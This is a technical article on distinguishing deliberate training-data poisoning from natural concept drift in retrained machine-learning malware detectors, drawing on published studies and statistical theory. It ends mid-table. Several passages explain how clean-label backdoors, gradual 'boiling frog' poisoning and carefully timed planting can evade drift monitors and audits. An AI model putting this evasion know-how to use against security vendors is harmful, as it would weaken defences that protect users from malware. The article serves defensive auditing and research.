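# Telling training-data poisoning from concept drift in retrained malware detectors

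## How malware detectors are retrained, and why drift and poisoning look alike

A malware detector is a program that sorts files and apps into malware and legitimate software, called goodware. Older detectors compare each file with signatures of known threats. Security companies increasingly add machine-learning classifiers, which are statistical models fitted to large collections of labelled examples, because a classifier can flag a file that no analyst has examined. But classifiers become outdated quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a classifier on a year of Android apps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months of new apps.

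Companies retrain malware detectors often, each time using new files from outside, many from sources open to anyone. Most changes in those files are concept drift, a shift over time in the samples a detector receives or in the relation between their features and labels. An attacker can also plant or alter training data to change what the next model does, which is called poisoning. When a new version of a detector starts to behave oddly, either may be the cause.

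### One retraining cycle

A retraining cycle is one round of collecting new samples, labelling them, updating the model and deploying the new version. The best-known source of samples is VirusTotal, a scanning service to which anyone can submit a file. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), VirusTotal first searches its database for the file's hash, a kind of fingerprint. If the file is new, VirusTotal sends it to 71 outside security vendors, then stores and returns their verdicts. Antivirus companies also gather files from millions of customers' machines (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *Jigsaw Puzzle*, 2022). App stores supply much of the Android material, and researchers use AndroZoo, a large archive of apps.

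Vendors collect too many files to inspect each one carefully. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) says a vendor needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, largely because goodware is so varied: it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones, and the output of different compilers. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) think builders need too much data to accept only goodware of traceable origin.

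Software then reduces each file to a fixed list of numbers, called features, usually without running the file. Android features are mostly binary, set to 1 if the app requests a certain permission, calls a certain operating system function (an API call) or contains a certain web address, and 0 otherwise. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extracted 9.69 million such features from about a million Android apps dated 2013 to 2025, and kept 4,561 after discarding those that hardly varied between apps. Windows features are mostly numeric. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) recently updated the standard research set, which has 2,568 features, including the file's size, how random its bytes look, the sizes of its sections, counts of informative strings and the date of its signing certificate.

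Labels come from antivirus votes. VirusTotal gives no single verdict, so its users must choose how many vendors have to call a file malicious before it counts as malware. *MH-1M* (2025), another Android collection, provides eight versions of its labels, for thresholds from one vote to eight. Haque and colleagues counted files with zero votes as goodware and those with four or more as malware, and discarded files with one to three. A threshold of ten would have removed 58% of their malware. Before labelling, Joyce and colleagues made sure that every apparently harmless file had a second scan at least 30 days after its first submission. They kept as goodware only files with no detections, and required detections from five unrelated vendors for malware.

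Waiting helps because verdicts change. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no vendor detected at first but enough vendors later called malicious. A pipeline that labelled them on the first day would have trained on them as goodware. Verdicts also change from malicious to benign. Of the 21,359 apps from 2017 that Haque and colleagues had labelled malware, 1,108 now count as benign on VirusTotal, compared with 25 of the 46,355 from 2020. So wrong labels get into training data without anyone planting them, and more in some years than in others. Some teams use active learning, in which experts label a small number of selected new samples. *Trident* (2026) calls it the predominant technique for countering drift.

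The vendor trains a new model on the enlarged collection, then validates it on files it was not trained on, preferably newer ones. Joyce and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks, where it caught 94.48% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the vendor is satisfied with the results, it releases the new version to customers, whose machines supply files for the next cycle.

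### What drifts

Each sample has features x and a label y. Three things can change over time: the mix of features, P(x); the share of malware, P(y); and the probability that a sample with given features is malware, P(y|x). Statisticians use "concept drift" only for the last. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) gives the example of a new malware family (a group of related samples) that a detector cannot distinguish from goodware using the chosen features. The paper notes that security researchers routinely use the term for all three changes. This wider meaning suits an auditor, who seldom knows at first which change has occurred.

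*FARM* (2026) separates drift caused by new malware families from drift caused by new variants of old ones. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) uses a finer scheme from an early study of the problem, *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012). Malware authors fix bugs, add functions and port their programs to other systems. They also repack or encrypt them to escape detection. Sometimes a new compiler version or an updated library alters the finished file without the author intending it. Compilers and libraries change goodware in the same way. *ADAPT* (2025) adds that updated APIs and new functions in legitimate apps shift the features a detector receives, often without changing what those features imply about the label.

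New families seem to do more damage than variants. Joyce and colleagues isolated 2,709 test files from 75 families absent from their training data and found them clearly harder to detect, while later versions of known families gave little trouble. Their score for the new families, 0.899 against 0.997 for the whole test set, exaggerates the gap, because it came from a mix with only one malicious file to every 112 benign ones, and the measure falls as malware gets rarer. Chow (2023) looked for the causes of a well-known fall in Android detection, and according to the abstract in King's College London's *CYS Research Seminar* (2023), the rise of two families explains most of it. *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race* instead attributes most drift to familiar samples dropping out of circulation, and finds individual families remarkably stable. The two accounts are compatible if drift depends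 more on which families are circulating than on how each one mutates. Haque and colleagues followed ten families present every year from 2013 to 2024 and found that most were steady, but a few, such as *umpay* and *dnotua*, changed abruptly around 2017 and 2018.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual and recurring drift, and describes abrupt drift as the easiest to detect. A batch of planted files would most resemble abrupt drift.

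### What poisoning aims at

Some attackers poison a detector to lower its accuracy in general, which is called availability poisoning. Dolejš and colleagues tested this on a Windows detector by adding disguised malware labeled as goodware to its training data. When these files made up 2.85% of the training data, the share of malware caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. Performance held steady when the same kind of files were labeled correctly, so the wrong labels caused the drop. The experiment was small, with 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning.

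A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen feature pattern, the trigger. The attacker wants malware with the trigger to pass as goodware and everything else to work as before, since a detector that fails visibly will soon be replaced. Attackers usually cannot choose labels, because dozens of antivirus products assign them, so they use clean-label poisoning, in which the planted files are goodware and are correctly labelled as such. Severi and colleagues were the first to study clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers, and showed that they work on Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps. Yang and colleagues later developed Jigsaw Puzzle, a backdoor that protects only the attacker's own malware family and leaves other malware detectable even when it carries the trigger.

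Tian and colleagues cut detection of malware carrying a trigger to nearly zero by planting files amounting to only 0.01% of the goodware in the training set. The attacker in that test had full knowledge of the data and the model, but the attack stayed strong when the attacker knew less.

The border between poisoning and drift is less sharp than these definitions suggest, because adversaries cause most malware drift. *Trident* describes malware developers who submit early versions to public scanners and revise them until nothing detects the file. Some of those early versions may well end up in a training set, but the developers meant to evade current detectors, and any effect on later ones is incidental. Whether a sample is poison depends on the purpose behind it, which the file's features do not record.

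### Four symptoms with two explanations

A retrained detector may miss a malware family that the previous version caught because the family has changed. The vendor may also have trained mainly on recent data, so that the new model lost what the old one had learned from older samples, an effect called catastrophic forgetting that Haque and colleagues discuss. Every retraining also changes the verdict on some samples. Poisoning aimed at one family has the same result. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, point out that such poisoning barely changes overall accuracy, but that testing a few files from each family exposes the loss. This test doesn't identify the cause, and it may miss a backdoor, because the detector still catches members of the family that lack the trigger.

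A retrained detector may suddenly treat a feature as a sign of goodware. A clean-label backdoor aims to cause this change, but it also happens when honest developers adopt a new API or library before malware authors do, so that the feature occurs almost only in goodware in the new batch. Haque and colleagues tracked which features mattered to a detector from month to month, and they name retraining, shifts in the data and adversarial influence as possible reasons for such changes. Checking who uploaded the files doesn't settle much either. Shapira and colleagues consider an attacker whose pattern reaches goodware through a shared public code library, in which case the uploaders are innocent and the event looks like an ordinary library update.

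Clusters of unfamiliar samples are normal in malware data. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 families in 64 weeks of files, and 3,124 of them had five members or fewer. A drift detector, which scores how far a sample lies from the data a classifier was trained on, may flag both a small new family and a small planted batch. Severi and colleagues make a similar point about goodware, noting that their planted files were hard to find partly because legitimate software is so diverse.

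The pattern of errors does not reveal whether drift or poisoning caused a drop in accuracy, at least in the two cases that can be compared. When Haque and colleagues tested a classifier trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, the share of malware it missed rose from under 2% to about 51% on apps from 2016 and 2017, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The poisoned detector of Dolejš and colleagues also missed more malware, while its false-alarm rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The first model was old and the second freshly retrained, and the changes differed greatly in size, but the direction of the errors was the same. The poisoned detector's ability to rank malware above goodware hardly changed (a score of 0.992 both before and after), but its cut-off for raising an alarm moved from 0.60 to 0.79, so an engineer could easily mistake the poisoning for a badly chosen threshold.

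### What an auditor has and lacks

The auditor needs to determine whether the new version behaves as it does because someone planted something in the latest batch. The auditor usually has the old model, the new model, the new batch with its antivirus votes and submission dates, and an archive of older samples. With these, the auditor can run both models on the same files, compare the features they rely on, measure how far the new samples lie from the old, and retrain with part of the batch left out.

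True labels are scarce for the newest files, which matter most. Kalný and colleagues observe that labels in malware detection often arrive after a significant delay, which limits any method that relies on counting errors.

The more serious gap is the lack of a model version known to be clean. The old model is the natural reference, but it came out of the same pipeline one cycle earlier, from the same public feeds and the same kind of votes. If an attacker had already planted samples by then, the old and new models may share the backdoor, in which case comparing them won't reveal it. The archive has the same weakness. Several proposed defences assume that clean data is available. Shapira and colleagues suggest training one of their detection tools on benign files known to be clean. Dolejš and colleagues built a filter from three models that had to agree before a file entered the training set.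 It stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered planted files and kept 84.5% of the legitimate data, but they had trained those models on a separate portion of the data that they had kept free of planted files. At best, a real vendor has a small set of its own vetted files, which Severi and colleagues mention in passing, and that set is far too small to train on alone.

The auditor also cannot easily get a control from elsewhere, for example by training a second model on someone else's collection from the same months. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, evaluated detectors on two widely used Android datasets covering the same period and found very different performance. Two models trained on different collections could therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to drift or poisoning.

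## What theory says can be told from the data alone

Suppose an auditor ignores the models for now and looks only at two batches of labelled files, last cycle's and the new one. Statisticians have a standard description of a batch that may contain planted files. Peter Huber proposed it in 1964, and Kamath's survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) covers its modern uses. Let N be the distribution of files that natural sources would have supplied this cycle, Q the distribution of planted files, and ε the planted share. The new batch is then a sample from the mixture

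M = (1 − ε)N + εQ.

Each distribution is over a file's label as well as its features, so the contamination model covers both mislabelled files and clean-label poisoning. M is the only distribution the auditor sees. Kamath remarks that the causes of contamination range from a curator's honest mistakes to a poisoning attack, and the same equation describes them all.

An auditor who suspects poisoning would propose some Q and some ε above zero. A sceptic can always reply that nobody planted anything, so ε is zero, and that natural sources now follow M itself because software changed a bit more than the auditor thought. Every possible batch has the same probability under both explanations, so collecting more files doesn't help to choose between them. Strange-looking files don't help either, because without a limit on natural change they may be natural too.

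Even an auditor who knew the planted share, ε, could not in general recover N exactly. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves that no algorithm, however slow, can in general reconstruct N from such a mixture with an error below ε/(1 − ε) in total variation distance. For a planted share of 1%, that limit is about 1.01%.

### When natural change has a limit

The total variation distance between two distributions of files is the largest difference between the shares they give to any one set of files. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no files in common. If the distance between last month's and this month's files is 0.05, no category of file, however it is defined, has grown or shrunk by more than 5 percentage points.

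Now let the auditor know that natural change in one cycle never exceeds some distance δ. The bound below is a new derivation from Huber's model, not a published result about malware. Call last cycle's distribution O, and suppose at first that nothing drifted, so that N = O. Then

TV(O, M) = ε · TV(O, Q) ≤ ε.

If ε is no larger than δ, the poisoned batch lies within the range that drift alone could reach, and "no poison, more drift" fits again. If natural sources did drift, by a distance η, the triangle inequality gives

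TV(O, M) ≤ (1 − ε)η + ε.

With 1% poison and a drift limit of 5%, the right-hand side stays at or below 5% as long as η is at most 4.04%. So unless natural drift that month exceeded about four-fifths of its limit, the attacker could plant any files at all and still leave a batch that drift could have produced. In a month when drift reached the full 5%, the total could come to 5.95%, and an auditor with perfect measurements might notice the excess. An attacker can avoid that by planting in a month with little drift, or by planting files that resemble last month's.

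The limit helps against large-scale poisoning. If 10% of a batch consists of planted files of a wholly new kind, no permitted drift explains it. But attacks can succeed with far less, such as the 0.01% of the goodware that Tian and colleagues planted. Even if all of those files arrived in a single batch a tenth the size of the whole collection, they would make up at most about 0.1% of that batch. To rule out such an attack using the limit, the auditor would have to know that natural change stays below 0.1% per cycle. That is hard to believe of a feed in which Joyce and colleagues counted thousands of families in little more than a year.

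Drift can take files out of circulation, whereas an attacker who only uploads files can't. Accordingly, the distributions within a given total variation distance form a strictly larger set than Huber's mixtures, which describe planting (*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, 2024). Planting 1% leaves every existing kind of file with at least 99% of its former share. If a family falls from 10% of one batch to 4% of the next, 1% poisoning cannot explain the drop, and the auditor can conclude that drift occurred. An auditor can therefore sometimes prove drift from the files alone, but can prove poisoning only with a limit on drift already in hand.

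### Finite samples make it harder

So far the auditor has known O and M exactly, but a real auditor has only finite samples. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a detector can achieve with finite samples. The training set is equally likely to be clean or partly backdoored, and the detector has to guess which. If the detector knows the exact distributions of both clean and planted samples, it faces an ordinary statistical test and may do well. If it knows the clean distribution but not the attacker's, and the set of possible samples is infinite, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some backdoor on which it does no better than chance. This holds even when clean and planted samples hardly overlap.

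Suppose clean files are spread evenly over an enormous space of possibilities, and planted files over a small part of it that the detector doesn't know. The clean source could have produced any of the planted files, so their concentration can be detected only when the batch is large enough for files to repeat.

With a finite number K of possible samples, the minimum training set size grows roughly as √(βK · ln(1/2α)), where α is the tolerated error and β is the permitted overlap between clean and planted data. With α at 10% and β at 0.001, Pichler and colleagues get at least 10^5 samples for a small medical table and 10^116 for black-and-white images of digits. The same formula gives about 10^685 samples for the 4,561 yes-or-no features that Haque and colleagues kept for Android apps.

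That figure is a worst case over all conceivable distributions, and real apps occupy a tiny part of the space. Pichler and colleagues stress that the theorem does not rule out detection in particular settings, and they conclude that a poisoning detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data. The malware auditor's problem is harder than theirs in at least one way, because they assume a fixed clean distribution, while clean malware data drifts over time.

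Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, reach what sounds like the opposite result, that poisoning that works is always detectable. For each of two datasets, their test builds the set of samples that would look typical of it, then infers poisoning if the two sets overlap less than clean data would allow. They tried it on images, including traffic signs, with error rates close to those of the best existing methods. The guarantee requires the clean data to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the samples carries no information. A malware feed breaks this condition every month even without an attacker, so an alarm could come from drift or poisoning. Their definition of poisoning covers attackers who alter samples already in a dataset. It does not directly cover attackers who add new ones, which is the easier way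 to poison a malware feed, although Esfandiari and colleagues think their framework can detect those attacks too.

### Information that breaks the tie

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use images to show why telling a planted trigger from a natural feature requires outside information. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. In the unmodified collection, a tennis ball already has the same effect, pulling other images towards the class "tennis ball". A defence that flags the hat has no principled reason not to flag the ball. Every defence they reviewed rests on an assumption, for instance that planted samples form a separate cluster inside the model or that the trigger is small, and an attacker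 who knows the assumption can violate it. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, the one for which a single extra example changes the model most. In a malware feed, a popular new advertising library might well fit that description.

A trusted reference set gives an auditor a different kind of information, and the gain can be large. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies how much a small verified dataset can help in learning from a large unverified one. If a feature appears in 1% of the new batch, an auditor may want to know whether it came from natural sources. If it did, the chance that 300 trusted files from the same month would all lack it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking all 4,561 features at once, with the usual correction for multiple tests, raises the requirement to roughly 1,140 files. For a feature that appears in only 0.01% of the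 batch, the auditor needs about 30,000 files even when checking no other features.

Trustworthy clean files for comparison are hard to get. An old clean set only shows that something has changed since it was collected. A current set from another collection may differ for reasons other than poisoning, as the two Android datasets of Chow and colleagues did. Checking that a file is harmless isn't enough, because clean-label poison is harmless goodware. The auditor would have to vet where the files came from, for example by getting them directly from established publishers.

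A limit on drift is more useful if the auditor picks features that hardly drift. Singh and colleagues proposed choosing features this way. They examined more than 3,500 samples from three Windows malware families, after removing the packing that disguises the code, and found that counts of pairs of adjacent machine instructions barely changed over five years. They also trained four types of classifier on older and on newer samples. For three of the types, the two versions differed by less than half a percentage point in telling malware from goodware. The evidence is thin because many samples were near-copies of one another (795 in one family had the same timestamp). An attacker can also put the trigger in some other feature.

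The auditor can also add a suspected trigger to known malware and check whether the model's verdict flips. A flip is strong evidence that a weakness exists, but weaker evidence about where it came from. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports backdoor-like behaviour in image models whose training data nobody had poisoned, and the tennis ball is another example. A vendor should probably fix such a weakness whether or not poisoning caused it.

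The mixture argument doesn't apply to facts about how samples arrived, such as account histories and upload times, because they aren't in the feature list. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, propose that whoever creates a dataset sign a record containing its cryptographic hash, so that anyone training on it can verify that nobody has altered it since. They prefer this to statistical detection, which produces both false alarms and misses. Signing would reveal tampering with an archive between collection and training. It offers little protection against an attacker who openly submits a harmless program containing a trigger, because the record would correctly show that the file is unchanged.

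### Changes that escape a monitor

Vendors may monitor a stream of files for change without trying to identify the cause. Many monitoring tools compare two time windows of the stream instead of scoring single files. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) identifies exactly which changes such tools miss in the ideal case of unlimited data and a sound measure of distance between the windows. A tool misses a change if and only if, in every pair of windows it compares, every set of files has the same average share in both windows.

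Which changes a drift detector can miss depends on its windows. With two adjacent sliding windows of 30 days, it misses any pattern that repeats every 30 days. If the reference window is fixed, the pattern must also have the same average as the reference period to go undetected. If the reference window keeps growing, the detector can miss changes within the window's initial stretch, provided that the stream afterwards stays constant at that stretch's average. An attacker who was already active during the reference period and then kept the planted share steady would satisfy this last condition. A detector that updates in chunks can miss any change within a chunk, such as a monthly retraining batch.

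Hinder and colleagues confirmed the predictions on synthetic streams of 1,000 samples, with 500 runs for each setting. When streams were designed to evade detection, the lowest p-value in the stream stayed above 0.2 in at least nine runs out of ten, so the test would not raise an alarm. On nearly all other streams it was close to zero. Lengthening the reference window from 100 to 150 samples revealed some of the hidden drift, and combining detectors with different windows leaves fewer kinds of drift undetectable. They add that hidden drift may be numerically unstable, so an attacker with imperfect control over timing could struggle to produce it. A test's insensitivity to some kinds of drift can also be useful. On pressure readings from a water network, a test with a one-week window did not respond to the weekly cycle in demand and mainly detected a leak.

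An attacker may also want a monitor to report a change that never happened. In *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, Li and Yu (2021) altered part of a record of Beijing's air pollution. A standard method then missed the two shifts it had found in the original record and reported a false one, while their own method found the same two shifts in both versions. They also proved that no method can reliably locate a shift in the average of a single measurement if the shift is smaller than about √ε times the standard deviation of the noise, up to a constant, where ε is the fraction of contaminated data. With 1% contamination, that limit is around a tenth of a standard deviation.

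Poisoning the data slowly serves an attacker better than either trick. In 2012, Singh and colleagues found so little drift in three malware families that they suggested classifiers might stay reliable on them for long periods, unless someone mounted a "boiling frog" attack, which poisons the data gradually. They took the term from a 2009 study of poisoned anomaly detectors. In Huber's model, suppose an attacker increases the planted share by one percentage point a month and there is no natural drift. Consecutive batches then differ by at most 1%, well within a 5% limit, but after a year planted files make up 12% of the batch. Comparing that batch with the one from a year earlier doesn't distinguish poisoning from drift, because drift of up to 5% a month could have moved the distribution by as much as 60% in that time. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists this slow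 approach, as accumulative poisoning, among techniques that future attackers could develop.

### Deliberate change that is not poisoning

Calling drift "natural" is a simplification in this field. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe drift that an adversary causes on purpose by probing a deployed classifier, learning how it responds, and designing new malware to evade it. In their account, this adversarial drift affects only the malicious class, depends on the classifier in use, and is always intended to defeat that classifier. They criticise most drift-handling methods for treating change as benign and assuming that updating the model is enough to fix it.

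A suspicious change confined to goodware is not evasion as they define it. It could be a clean-label backdoor, which arrives through goodware, but it could also come from a new compiler or library.

Evasion can also blur the line between drift and poisoning, because malware written only to evade today's scanners can enter the training set labelled as goodware. Sethi and Kantardzic discuss an extreme form of evasion in which attackers copy legitimate files so closely that the two classes overlap and retraining on the existing features no longer works. In Huber's equation, one could count such files under N, as drift, or under Q, as poison. The choice changes ε but not M, so no analysis of M can determine which to use.

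When a vendor decides how to handle a sample, its effect on the next model is often a better guide than the motive behind it. Evasive malware is useful training data if its label is correct and needs relabelling if it isn't. Goodware that exists only to carry a trigger should be removed. Motive matters a good deal only in this last case, because the same file from an honest developer would be worth keeping.

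### How often an alarm would mean poisoning

If poisoning is rare, most of a test's alarms can be false even when it separates the two causes well. Suppose 1 update in 200 is poisoned, and a test flags 90% of poisoned updates and 10% of updates that have merely drifted. Among 2,000 updates, 10 are poisoned and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags 199 of the other 1,990, so only 9 of the 208 alarms, about 4%, are correct. If the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, there are about 20 false alarms and about 31% of alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.45%.

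Security researchers have known about this problem since Stefan Axelsson described it for intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raise false alarms on around 1 harmless event in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are correct, but warns that it misleads when a test set contains too many of the rare cases. The example test, with 10% false alarms, would have a precision of 90% in a laboratory trial where half the models were poisoned. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all backdoor defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones. Precision can't be calculated from such results.

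A pass on the same test is more useful than an alarm. With 10% false alarms, an update that passes has about a 0.06% chance of being poisoned, down from 0.5%. But this depends on the 90% detection rate, which an attacker who knows the test will try to lower. If the attacker plants files so that drift could equally have produced the batch, a test that uses only the batch must flag poisoning and drift equally often, and neither result changes the odds of poisoning.

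The figure of 1 in 200 is an assumption. Nobody knows the true rate of poisoned updates or can estimate it from reported incidents, because a backdoor that works may never be discovered. If attackers poisoned 1 update in 20, about 32% of alarms from the test with a 10% false-alarm rate would be correct. At 1 in 2,000, about 0.4% would be.

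## Tracking performance over time

An auditor can seldom tell from a batch of files whether drift or poisoning shaped it, so they may turn to the detector's results. A vendor that keeps its old models and a dated archive of files can test each model on files from the months after its training and plot the monthly scores. The scores usually fall over time, which researchers call time decay. The auditor wants to know whether poisoning changes the curve in a way that drift doesn't.

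### Testing a detector fairly

A decay curve is useful only if the test resembles real use. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) argue in *TESSERACT* that many published malware tests do not resemble real use. They set three constraints that together make an evaluation time-aware.

First, every training file must be older than every test file. The common alternative, ten-fold cross-validation, shuffles the whole collection, splits it into tenths, and tests on each tenth after training on the other nine. The training set then probably contains a member of every malware family in the test set, including families that would still have been unknown when the detector was deployed.

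The second constraint is that malware and goodware must come from the same periods. If all the malware is older, a newly introduced API call will occur only in goodware, and a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones. A mismatch can also lower the score. When Kan and colleagues took malware and goodware from separate periods, Drebin, a well-known Android classifier, had an F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.47 when the periods matched.

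Finally, the test set must contain about the same proportion of malware as the detector would meet in practice. For Android they chose 10%, from estimates that run from 6% to 16.3%, and they warn against treating that figure as a universal benchmark. The proportion affects precision, and therefore F1. For example, a detector that catches 80% of malware and raises a false alarm on 5% of goodware has an F1 of 0.71 if one file in ten is malicious and 0.89 if nine in ten are.

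To see how much the constraints matter, Kan and colleagues sampled 259,230 Android apps dated 2014 to 2018. They compared Drebin, a linear model over yes-or-no features, with DeepDrebin, a neural network using the same features. With cross-validation and 90% malware in both training and testing, each scored 0.98. At 10% malware, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When the models trained on 2014 alone and were tested on each month of the next four years, both averaged about 0.5. A real feed is harder still, because it includes apps with only a few antivirus detections, which the study left out. These made up about 9% of the archive it drew on.

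### Condensing the curve into one number

AUT, or area under time, averages a detector's performance over successive test periods. If f(k) is the score in period k and there are N periods, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1.

Each term is the mean of two neighbouring periods, so the first and last periods count half as much as the others. For example, a detector with F1 scores of 0.85, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55 over four months has neighbouring means of 0.775, 0.675 and 0.60, which average to an AUT of 0.683. A second detector with scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60 has neighbouring means of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.55. Its AUT is also 0.683, although it fell sharply in the third month while the first detector declined steadily. AUT works well for its purpose of comparing detectors, but an auditor looking for a sudden event needs the curve.

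The length of the test can also change which detector scores higher. DeepDrebin, a neural network, had an AUT of 0.64 over the first 24 months against Drebin's 0.61, but over all 48 months it had 0.49 against Drebin's 0.50. Kan and colleagues had concluded from an earlier, shorter dataset that deep learning held up better over time, and they withdrew that conclusion when the lead disappeared over the longer period.

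F1 also doesn't show which errors a detector makes. Raising the share of malware in Drebin's training data from about 10% to 55% barely changed AUT, which went from 0.50 to 0.51. But false alarms over the four years rose from 3,201 to 12,053, and missed malware fell from 13,251 to 10,409.

Poisoning can raise F1. The Windows detector that Dolejš and colleagues poisoned missed more malware but raised fewer false alarms. In a test set with 10% malware, its error rates give an F1 of 0.85 before the attack and 0.89 after it, so a plot of monthly F1 scores would have shown an improvement. With equal numbers of malware and goodware, the same rates give a fall from 0.96 to 0.92. An auditor should therefore plot precision and the share of malware caught separately.

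### How large normal decay is

Malware detectors get worse over time even without poisoning, so any sign of poisoning has to stand out against that decline. In the longest recent record, Haque and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The best at the start, an ensemble of decision trees, had an F1 of 0.975 on held-out apps from the same two years, but averaged 0.595 on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 0.472 on apps from 2018 to 2025. All four classifiers finished between 0.42 and 0.48.

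The starting score is somewhat inflated. The held-out apps came from the last month of each year, so those from December 2013 were older than the 2014 training data, which breaks the first constraint. Haque and colleagues also aimed for equal numbers of malware and goodware, so that a model would see a wider range of malware. At 10% malware, the same error rates would give a starting F1 of about 0.88. The fall is large even from 0.88, and it can be quick. Chen and colleagues' detector lost nearly a quarter of its F1 within six months.

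Normal decay is not smooth either. The scores of Haque and colleagues' classifiers dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017 and again between 2023 and 2024, but rose without retraining from 2019 to 2022. Haque and colleagues conclude that data from those years had drifted less from the training data than data from 2017 and 2018. In the study by Kan and colleagues, Drebin's quarterly AUT rose from 0.31 to 0.46 during the third year, then fell from 0.55 to 0.14 between the last two quarters. As far as anyone knows, neither dataset was poisoned.

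The amount of decay also depends on the data. On API Graph, an older Android collection, the same tree ensemble went from 0.86 to 0.67 and stayed there for four more years. Windows and PDF files drifted more slowly in tests by Kan and colleagues. A Windows detector trained on the first three months of 2017 had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, and a PDF detector had 0.97 over ten weeks, which may be too short a time for drift to show. The Windows curve drops at the start of 2018. The 2018 part of that dataset contains more evasive malware by design, so at least some of the drop came from how the files were chosen. An auditor could easily have read the drop as a sudden change in malware or as an attack.

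Vendors retrain their detectors, which flattens the performance curve. When Kan and colleagues retrained every month on all the new apps, AUT over 48 months rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin. This required 201,490 labels, but they cite an estimate that an average company can label only 80 files a day by hand, or about 117,000 in four years. When they labelled only 1% of each month's apps, a total of 1,993, AUT was 0.63 for Drebin and 0.65 for DeepDrebin. The normal curve therefore depends on the labelling budget as well as the malware, so an auditor has to compare a vendor's curve with that vendor's own history.

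*Revisiting Static Feature-Based Android Malware Detection using Machine Learning* (2024), which tested six kinds of model on two Android datasets, reports that performance also varies with a model's random starting values. A vendor can therefore train twice on identical files and get two different performance curves. Training each version several times shows roughly how large a change must be before it needs an explanation.

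### What flipped labels do to the curve

McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning*, followed poisoned detectors through four years of updates. They used the 259,230 apps from the *TESSERACT* study, training on those from 2014 and testing on each month from 2015 to 2018. Before the first training, they flipped the labels of up to 16% of the training set. This is label-flip poisoning, a simple form of availability poisoning. Each month after that, active learning picked the apps the model was least certain about, up to 16% of the month's apps, and the team retrained the model with those added. They tested a linear classifier, a random forest (another ensemble of decision trees) and a neural network.

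Beside each poisoned model they ran a clean model whose training labels nobody had flipped. Recovery means that the two curves converge, and they measure it with three quantities:

- The tolerance margin is the largest gap in F1 that still counts as recovered.
- The intercept is the first month in which the poisoned model comes within that margin of the clean one.
- The recovery rate is the percentage of months, from the intercept onwards, that the poisoned model spends within the margin.

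Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the test lasts ten months. The poisoned model trails by more than 0.05 for three months and comes within the margin in the fourth, so the intercept is 4. If it is within the margin in five of the seven months from the fourth to the tenth, the recovery rate is 71%.

At a margin of 0.05, the average intercept was 9 months and the average recovery rate was 70%. The recovery rate fell to 53% at a margin of 0.01 and 42% at a margin of zero. More flipped labels delayed the intercept even when active learning labelled many apps. The choice of classifier mattered less than the amounts of poison and labelling. McFadden and colleagues call this passive recovery because vendors adopt active learning to deal with drift, and it repairs the damage as a by-product.

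Some models never recovered, which the averages don't show. McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier version of the experiment in *RPAL*, with 129,728 apps, two years of testing and a margin of 0.02. The table gives Drebin's intercept, in months, for each combination of poisoning and labelling.

| Share of new apps labelled | 2% of labels flipped | 4% flipped | 8% flipped | 16% flipped |
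|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 16 | 21 | not within 24 |
| 4% | 8 | 12 | 19 | not within 24 |
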